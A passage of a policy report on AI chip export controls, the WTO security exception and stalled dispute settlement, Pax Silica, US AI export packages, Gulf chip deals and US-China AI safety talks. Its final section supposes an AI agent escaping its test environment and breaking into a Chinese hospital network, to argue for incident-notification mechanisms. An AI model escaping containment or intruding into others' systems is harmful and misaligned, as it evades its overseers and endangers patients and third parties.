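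When a government restricts technology exports, a breach of GATT rules is easy to show. Article XI forbids export bans and restrictive licences, and the 1988 semiconductor panel applied it to Japanese measures much milder than a ban. Treating Japan better than China also breaks the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule. *From Innovation to Security* explains that governments therefore depend on Article XXI, the security exception, to justify these restrictions.

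The exception for nuclear materials does not help the United States, because chips are not fissionable material. The exception for military supplies is more promising, since it covers goods that are not weapons and does not require an emergency. If the buyer were a Chinese weapons laboratory, the United States would probably win.

A cloud company is a harder case because it might use almost all its chips for online shopping and rent a few to the armed forces. A panel would have to decide whether the purpose that counts is the seller's, the buyer's or the Chinese state's, and how indirect the supply may be. The four security rulings since 2019 were all decided under the emergency limb, so they leave these questions open. However, the Russia panel said in passing that "relating to" requires a "close and genuine relationship" between the measure and its aim.

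The United States could point to China's policy of civil–military fusion, which gives private firms a military role. China could reply that an exception for anything an army might use has no natural limit, since armies also use trucks and wheat. A panel might accept a ban on selling to companies with known military customers but hesitate over one that covers every company in China.

If that limb failed, the United States would need to show an emergency. Its rivalry with China looks more like an emergency than a steel glut does, especially if a panel regards the dispute over Taiwan as latent armed conflict or heightened tension. But the two countries have embassies in each other's capitals and trade on a vast scale, so a panel would probably find no emergency if it required a breakdown in relations, as the panel in the Hong Kong case did.

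The exception is also hard to apply to a rivalry that builds up over years, because a control must begin during the emergency. *If I Were an Appellate Body*, a series on a trade law blog, objects that looking for a breakdown ties the exception to a specific point in time and leaves unclear how long the breakdown must last.

An emergency with China might justify controls on other countries. Chaisse and Olaoye note that the Hong Kong panel did not require an emergency to arise between the parties to a dispute. The United States could therefore cite an emergency with China to defend the November 2026 licences for chips going to Malaysia, if it could show a plausible risk that the chips would end up serving Chinese companies.

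A panel that found an emergency would then ask whether the ban could plausibly protect American security. It probably could, because advanced chips can help design weapons and analyse intelligence, and the panel would not ask whether a narrower ban would be enough. Washington would have more trouble showing good faith. The Russia panel called relabelling trade interests as security interests a "glaring example" of abuse. In 2025 the United States allowed sales of the H20 chip again as part of a deal on rare earths. Brewster, in *Trade Law in an Era of Geopolitical Rivalry*, adds that the administration has sought 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from sales to China. A government willing to allow sales for a share of the revenue will find it harder to argue that they endanger the country.

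A tariff on imported AI chips meant to help American factories would be harder to defend than the export ban. It would resemble the steel tariffs, and the government would have to explain how chips from an ally such as South Korea create an emergency.

Paragraph (a) would complicate any of these cases. The best evidence that a cloud company supplies the Chinese armed forces may come from spies, and the United States could refuse to produce it. Russia did something similar in 2018, when it described the crisis as a "hypothetical question" to avoid disclosing information.

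### China's case over the chip controls

China opened WTO dispute DS615 against the US on 12 December 2022, two months after the first US controls on advanced chips. *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* (Kanth, 2022) reports China's argument that Washington was stretching the concept of national security too far. China cited Article XI, the MFN rule, rules requiring trade regulations to be applied openly and fairly, and the agreements on services, investment and intellectual property.

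A WTO case starts with consultations between the two governments. If the consultations fail, the complainant can ask for a panel. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still lists DS615 as pending. The last steps it records are US replies in February 2023 to requests from Taiwan and Russia to join the consultations. Taiwan had pointed out that its chip companies earned 26 per cent of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021. In its reply to Taiwan, the United States reserved its position that the WTO cannot resolve national security issues.

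China has reasons not to pursue the dispute further. If it won, the United States could prevent the ruling from taking effect by appealing. A narrow reading of Article XXI could also threaten China's own controls on gallium, rare earths and AI technology, which it defends on security grounds. The lack of a ruling is therefore not evidence that the American controls are lawful.

### Appealing into the void

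The WTO's founders meant to make panel rulings hard to block. Members adopt a panel's report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The loser can appeal first, and members cannot adopt the report until the appeal is complete. The Appellate Body should have seven members and needs three to hear a case. Since appointments require consensus, one government can block them.

The United States began blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body under the first Trump administration, and by December 2019, Brewster writes, only one member was left. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. In September 2026 the United States blocked the start of the selection process for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

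A government that loses a case can now "appeal into the void". The appeal stays pending, so members cannot adopt the report and the winner cannot get WTO permission to retaliate. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, a law firm's note, says that the US appeal put the steel cases on hold indefinitely. The United States also appealed the Hong Kong ruling in January 2023. Such appeals have in effect brought back the old GATT veto, which Japan chose not to use in 1988.

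Some members have partly worked around the problem. In 2020 the European Union, China and others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which they agree in advance to let arbitrators hear appeals in disputes with each other. The United States has not joined, so China cannot use the arrangement in DS615. Japan joined in 2023, so if it challenged the export restrictions China imposed on it in January 2026, China could not block a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body without breaking its commitment under the arrangement. The WTO can therefore still enforce its rules in some disputes over strategic goods, but not against the United States, which has the most important AI chip controls.

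### The lapsed moratorium and the stalled reform talks

The weakening of the WTO also affects its ability to maintain existing agreements. In 1998 members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. They renewed this moratorium repeatedly, but it has now lapsed. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day WTO General Council meeting in October 2026 produced no concrete decision on the moratorium or on proposed reforms.

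The lapse allows a government to consider charging a duty when a company downloads a foreign AI model, but it does not impose one, and the government's other trade commitments may stand in the way. Collecting the duty would be difficult because a model has no obvious customs value and does not pass through a border post. Businesses may still delay investment if they cannot predict the rules. India and some other developing countries objected to renewal mainly because they feared losing revenue as trade moved online, and security had little to do with the long dispute.

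### What AI adds to older problems

The blockade disabled the Appellate Body almost three years before the first AI chip controls, so AI cannot have caused it. American officials accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers by reversing panels' findings of fact and interpreting members' domestic laws. The first big American use of the security exception in this period was to protect steel. Brewster also reports that Brazil, Canada and China have challenged the American tariffs of Trump's second term, and that the United States invoked Article XXI each time. Those tariffs covered most goods but largely spared chips.

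AI changes how much trade the exception could cover. The drafters of 1947 had in mind uranium, weapons and wartime supplies. The goods on the WTO's list of AI-enabling products made up 15 per cent of world trade in the first half of 2025. Many of these goods have no military buyer, but a broad reading of the military-supply limb could cover a large share of them.

Lawyers disagree about whether a government can use the GATT's security exception, Article XXI, to defend an unlawful subsidy, such as aid to a chip factory. The article excuses breaches of "this Agreement", meaning the GATT, but the WTO's limits on subsidies are in a separate agreement. If the exception does not apply to that agreement, a government could have a security defence for banning chip exports but none for an unlawful chip subsidy, even if both served the same aim.

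*From Innovation to Security* argues that governments increasingly treat intellectual property as a security asset. A chip contains designs and trade secrets, so a ban on exporting it also restricts access to knowledge. The American controls of 2022 went further and barred Americans from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. China's complaint in DS615 cites the patent rules, presumably because they give owners a right to license their inventions. According to the article, if "technological leadership" counts as an essential security interest, security measures become hard to distinguish from disguised protectionism.

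The article does not measure how often governments make this argument, so it is better evidence of a legal risk than of a change in practice. AI has probably given governments more reasons to use an exception they were already using and made the United States less willing to accept review. The second effect is hard to test because the United States used the same words about steel that it would use about chips.

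### Proposed repairs

One proposal would let affected countries "rebalance" by withdrawing trade benefits of equal value, without a ruling on whether the security claim is true. Trade experts Warren Maruyama and Alan Wolff have argued for immediate retaliation when a government relies on the security exception. For example, the United States could keep its steel tariffs, and Norway could raise tariffs on American goods by enough to offset its losses.

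Current rules make rebalancing in response to security measures difficult. The steel panel held that the WTO's agreement on safeguards, which provides for rebalancing, did not apply to the American tariffs because Washington had imposed them under Article XXI. In 2023 another panel ruled against China for treating the tariffs as safeguards and retaliating. USTR (2023) welcomed the ruling for recognising the tariffs as security measures, although the year before it had denied that panels could review such measures.

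A "non-violation" complaint might offer another route. The complainant argues that a measure has taken away a benefit it could reasonably have expected, even if the measure breaks no rule. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* notes that the United States seems to accept such complaints in security cases, but that they are hard to win.

Rebalancing works better as a response to tariffs than to export bans. A tariff on Norwegian steel reduces Norway's sales by an amount economists can estimate. When the United States bans chip exports, American firms lose the sales, and China loses whatever its companies would have done with the chips. Nobody can reliably estimate the value of China's loss, and a higher Chinese tariff on American soybeans would not replace the computing power. Small countries would also gain little from rebalancing, because their retaliation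 hardly hurts a large economy.

A committee for security measures would be less ambitious. Governments would notify new controls, explain their purpose and answer questions from affected countries. Blanchard (2026), in *On the Future of the Geoeconomic Environment*, treats discrimination as inevitable and proposes procedures for notification and consultation about it. She also wants governments to state their goals clearly and consider the harm to third countries before they act. Malaysia or Brazil could have used such a process to ask about the November 2026 chip rule before it took effect. The notification duty in the services agreement is a precedent. However, a committee could not make a government drop a measure, and paragraph (a) would still let the government keep its evidence secret.

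Narrower definitions would address the central legal dispute. Members could agree, for example, that the military-supply limb covers sales to a civilian company only if there is evidence that the company supplies an army. That would protect most Chinese cloud companies, but American officials would object that they cannot see who uses a chip after it is sold. Members can adopt a binding interpretation by a three-quarters majority, or 125 of the 166. The United States said after the steel rulings that it would seek an interpretation of Article XXI, presumably one confirming its right to decide for itself whether Article XXI covers its measures.

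A narrower definition would also be hard to enforce against the United States. Until the Appellate Body works again or the United States joins the interim arrangement, Washington could block any ruling based on the new wording by appealing it. Rebalancing and a committee do not depend on a final ruling, so they are more practical while the blockade lasts. They would also leave the American controls in place, which might make them acceptable to Washington but not to China.

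## Agreements among smaller groups of states and the role of the IMF and World Bank

Governments that cannot repair the WTO can still make agreements with partners they choose. Since 2025 the United States has set up a supply-chain group called Pax Silica, started a programme to sell American AI abroad and made separate chip deals with Gulf states. China has proposed a world body for AI cooperation.

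### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the founding Pax Silica declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology policy institute ITIF. The European Commission announced in June 2026 that it had signed for the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

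The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and AI models, but it commits the signatories to very little. They "encourage", "support" and "seek" cooperation without setting tariffs, deadlines, penalties or a complaints procedure. The closest the declaration comes to offering a benefit is a promise about AI technology, to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners", and it does not define "trusted". The signatories also intend to act against dumping and overcapacity, two common Western complaints about China, and to cooperate in enforcing their controls on sensitive technology. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration non-binding and finds no new semiconductor policies in it.

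On 15 November 2026 the seven founders, together with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a framework for identifying assets that need protection, namely technology whose theft could give an adversary a military advantage or economic leverage, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and data systems. A shared list of sensitive technologies could in time resemble CoCom's, but so far the ten governments have only proposed working groups. Neither the EU nor Taiwan signed, although their companies ASML and TSMC are among the suppliers hardest to replace.

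Pax Silica has so far led to little visible spending. In March 2026 the US State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. The system would verify each shipment with cryptographic records, use AI to estimate its risk, and let qualifying cargo clear customs faster. In the Philippines, which joined in April, the first infrastructure project is a planned industrial zone of 16.2 square kilometres, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*.

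The United States says the group is "not about isolating others", in a statement quoted in The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. American export controls already block some trade, but the declarations themselves block none. The cargo system could put outsiders at a disadvantage, depending on its design. Most-favoured-nation (MFN) treatment covers customs formalities as well as tariffs, so the system would probably break the MFN rule if only goods from signatory countries could qualify for faster clearance. It would probably comply if any shipper in the world could qualify by meeting the same security standard.

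### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI abroad. One purpose, quoted by CyberScoop, was to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The department launched the programme that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

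Companies apply in consortia, and each consortium must offer hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that officials received three times as many applications as they had expected. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the department's choice of the first 33 consortia in November. By then the department had renamed the programme, replacing "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence".

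American diplomats now offer these packages to foreign buyers. A chosen consortium can also get faster review of export licences and referrals for federal loans. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) warns that the government guarantees none of this.

The rules keep the programme under American leadership. The lead company must be American, and no member or subcontractor may come from a "country of concern", a category that includes China. Companies from other countries may join, but if one supplies the AI models or most of the hardware, the package normally needs a special exception and can be sold only in that company's home country. A French developer could therefore supply its own model for a package in France but not for one in Morocco, unless it published the model's weights and an American company deployed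 and supported them.

The US government presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of the value of its hardware comes from manufacturing in the United States. Officials also weigh security and other considerations when deciding whether the package serves the national interest. Many packages may not meet the 51 per cent test, because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, but officials can still approve them. WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods, with an exception for export loans on terms agreed at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A cheap federal loan tied to the 51 per cent test might be open to challenge, depending on its terms.

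It is unclear how much the programme adds to sales. Winter-Levy and Tawil argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the government should use it for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A fair evaluation would compare the chosen consortia with similar companies outside the programme, because the AI boom would have increased total sales even without the programme.

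### Chip deals with Gulf states

The Gulf deals are agreements between governments about particular buyers. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE could reportedly receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, and it promised to finance American data centres at least as large as its own. That November the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each.

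In August 2026 the Trump administration significantly relaxed its controls on AI exports to the UAE. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what the United States got in return. In November the administration made a deal with Qatar that allows exports of chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026).

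In the same month, Washington began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and Brazil, which have no such deal. Under MFN treatment, both countries would automatically receive the same easier access as the UAE. The United States could argue that security justifies the difference because the Gulf states had accepted better safeguards against diversion. That argument is hard to assess while the terms are unclear, and investment in American data centres does nothing to keep chips away from Chinese users.

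### China's proposed body and the comparison with the WTO

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China presented it as open to all countries and as a way to help poorer ones catch up. Chinese companies publish many of their best models, so China can promise wide access to them more easily than to chips, which it lacks. But the draft export limits of October 2026 could restrict the largest of those models, which would weaken the promise.

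| Arrangement | Equal treatment | Binding duties | Dispute settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | MFN treatment for all members, with exceptions | Yes | Panels, but a losing government can often block the ruling |
| Pax Silica | Access for "trusted partners" | None in the founding declaration | None |
| American AI Exports Program | Priority for chosen packages | Only for the companies taking part | None between governments |
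| Gulf chip deals | Terms differ by country | Licence conditions and investment promises | No public procedure |
| China's body, as proposed in 2025 | Open to all countries | None specified | None specified |

These arrangements do not replace the WTO, because they barely cover tariffs and give governments no way to enforce promises. They matter more for how they change governments' behaviour. A country that wants AI chips now has reason to focus on negotiating with the United States, and its WTO membership does not entitle it to the terms other countries received.

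### Dependence and protection

*The battle for AI sovereignty*, an essay from the Liechtenstein economics foundation ECAEF, argues that while an export control keeps technology from outsiders, Pax Silica also gives the leading state power over insiders, because members depend on the supply chain it builds. The essay compares this to a monetary system in which each member plans its economy around a currency that someone else issues.

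American conduct in 2026 supports part of this argument. The June order on Anthropic's models cut off customers in Japan and Britain, both founders of Pax Silica. The November licence rule covers Singapore, also a founder, which had signed the San Francisco Declaration the same month. Membership therefore did not reliably protect these countries from American controls.

The group itself may add little to this dependence. If Elcano is right that the declaration contains no new chip policies, a country that refused to sign would still need Nvidia's chips. Several members also have leverage, since South Korea makes most of the memory for AI chips and Japan supplies essential materials and machines. Dependence grows when a member gives up its alternatives. G42 had already said in 2023, before Pax Silica existed, that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to reassure its American partners.

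Supporters of agreements among small groups of states reply that the WTO makes most decisions by consensus, so one government can block them. A smaller group can act first and let others join later. The Information Technology Agreement of 1996 and the interim appeal arrangement of 2020 both began this way.

A more recent example is the Future of Investment and Trade Partnership, a group of small and medium-sized economies that includes Singapore and the UAE. In the *Declaration on Promoting Economic Resilience to Address Economic Security Risks*, published by the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, its members describe compliance with WTO rules as paramount to their economic security and acknowledge the importance of avoiding unnecessary export restrictions. Singapore and the UAE have also signed Pax Silica's texts, so their governments evidently do not regard the two approaches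 as incompatible. However, the declaration is not about AI, and the countries with the most important AI export controls do not belong to the partnership.

Whether a small group of states keeps trade open depends largely on who receives the benefits of its agreement. The 1996 agreement extended its zero tariffs to every WTO member. Pax Silica promises access only to partners that the others trust, so an excluded country can ask the members for access but has no rule that entitles it to access.

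### What middle powers can do

The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that talk of an arms race harms middle powers by making their national interest look like a matter of choosing a side. It defines middle powers broadly as the rich and middle-income countries other than the United States and China. The essay suggests that people may be confusing companies with countries: the leading AI companies are fighting for market share, where one firm gains mostly at another's expense, but a country can benefit from AI it did not invent, as countries did from electricity.

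About two-thirds of trade in manufactured goods consists of components, so no country can build the whole supply chain alone. The essay therefore advises each government to identify exactly where it is vulnerable. It also recommends support for open-source models, public purchasing that builds up domestic suppliers, and competition policy that stops a few large companies from shutting out new ones. It criticises Britain for choosing AI as a growth industry while signalling that it will be less strict with the dominant technology companies.

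The advice works better for models and applications than for chips. The essay finds that countries have some options in most parts of the AI supply chain, but almost none for the best chips. Huawei produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and Chinese customers want most of what it makes. A government can prepare for a cutoff by stockpiling or by renting computing power in several countries, but it cannot soon buy a comparable chip elsewhere.

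Joining a bloc is the quickest way to get investment and political attention. The Philippines gets an industrial zone, and India gets a place in a group that, according to the Carnegie Endowment, some commentators called a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints. Membership can also put pressure on domestic policy. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed a separate Pax Silica statement that favours growth over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A country that wanted stricter rules would have to weigh them against its standing in the group.

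Pooling compute lets countries share costs that few could bear alone. The EU already buys supercomputers jointly with its members, and its 2025 plan included four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Five would hold about half a million chips, which is enough for serious research and many public services but far fewer than the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Most of the chips would probably come from American companies, so pooling would reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers much more than its dependence on foreign chips.

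Buying from both sides keeps more suppliers available. The Bennett School essay describes how Vietnam combines its own technology company, FPT, and research on local language models with foreign partners. A government could similarly run a free Chinese model on American chips. The American export programme bars Chinese models from its packages, but its published rules do not stop a buyer from using them elsewhere. Washington might still forbid their use as a condition of a chip licence. Running two systems also costs more, and a small country may not have enough engineers to do it.

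In her Chatham House paper, Bego expects the securitisation of AI to push more countries to look for trusted alternatives, which could make the industry more multipolar and fragmented. With more suppliers, being cut off by one of them would be less dangerous for a middle power, but the incompatible national systems she foresees would make it more expensive for its software companies to operate abroad.

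### The IMF, World Bank and OECD

The international economic institutions have responded to AI mainly with research and advice. The IMF paper *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (Cazzaniga et al., 2024) estimates that AI could affect almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and about 60 per cent in rich countries. The IMF also publishes an index of how well prepared countries are for AI. Neither the paper nor the index gives governments money or places obligations on them.

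The IMF's work on subsidies bears more directly on Dafoe's hypothesis. The IMF working paper *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data* (Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 2,500 new industrial policy measures worldwide in 2023. When China, the EU or the United States subsidised a product, there was a 74 per cent chance that another of the three would subsidise the same product within a year. This pattern resembles the contest in Spencer and Brander's subsidy example, but it does not prove that one subsidy caused the next, because the governments may have been responding to the same event, such as a chip shortage.

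In 2024 the IMF issued guidance that its economists should examine industrial policy in their regular reviews of member countries when a policy matters for the country's stability or has significant effects abroad. A large chip subsidy could qualify. The economists can criticise the subsidy, but the government can ignore them unless it needs an IMF loan, and the countries with the largest AI programmes do not need one.

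The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has measured support for chip makers company by company. *Measuring Distortions in International Markets* (2019) found that 21 large semiconductor firms had received more than $50 billion in government support between 2014 and 2018, including cheap loans and investment on terms that private investors would not have offered. Government support for the industry was therefore already large before the chip controls, the recent subsidy programmes and the present AI boom. The OECD also adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024, but they are recommendations, and governments face no penalty for ignoring them.

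The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* advises poorer countries on electricity, internet access, data and skills, and recommends "small AI", meaning inexpensive applications that can run on ordinary phones. The Bank also lends for infrastructure. In 2025 its private-sector arm agreed to lend $100 million to Raxio, which builds data centres in Africa, as an ordinary investment under existing rules. Such loans may help a country host AI services, but they do not get it an American chip licence.

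In *Subsidies, Trade, and International Cooperation* (2022), the IMF, the OECD, the World Bank and the WTO called for better data on subsidies and more cooperation. They have since built a shared database. Better data could make it easier to challenge an unlawful subsidy, but the four bodies left the rules to governments.

None of this work has changed the lending rules of the IMF or the World Bank. The IMF can create a new kind of loan for a long-term danger, as it did in 2022 for climate change and pandemics, but it has not done so for AI. Evidence that securitising AI weakens the economic order therefore concerns the WTO much more than the IMF or the World Bank.

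Chip controls restrict goods, while the IMF's rules concern payments. Since 1952, the IMF has had its own procedure for payment restrictions imposed for security reasons. A member notifies the IMF of the restriction and may assume the IMF does not object unless it says so within 30 days. Governments have used this procedure for financial sanctions. If they began blocking payments for cloud computing or AI models on security grounds, the dispute over who decides what counts as security could reach the IMF too.

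### The US-China talks on AI safety

Security framing can also bring rivals together when each fears an accident or a misunderstanding. In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In their 2026 talks on AI safety, the two governments discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents.

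If an American company's AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese hospital network, Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A quick message explaining what had happened and how to stop the agent could prevent that. The governments would need to agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and to whom. They would also need to require companies to report incidents to their own government, which might not otherwise know about them.

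In a comparable agreement in 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. They did so while CoCom continued to deny the Soviet Union advanced technology, which suggests that two governments can cooperate on accidents without relaxing their trade controls. American policy fits this pattern, since the November rule on remote access tightened the chip controls in 2026, the same year as the talks.

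Reporting an incident, such as an escaped agent, might also reveal how capable a government's models were or how weak its security was, so the government would be tempted to keep quiet. A failed AI experiment inside a data centre is also much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion. Talks alone are therefore modest evidence of cooperation. It would be better to compare the incidents that each government reported with those that the other later discovered for itself.
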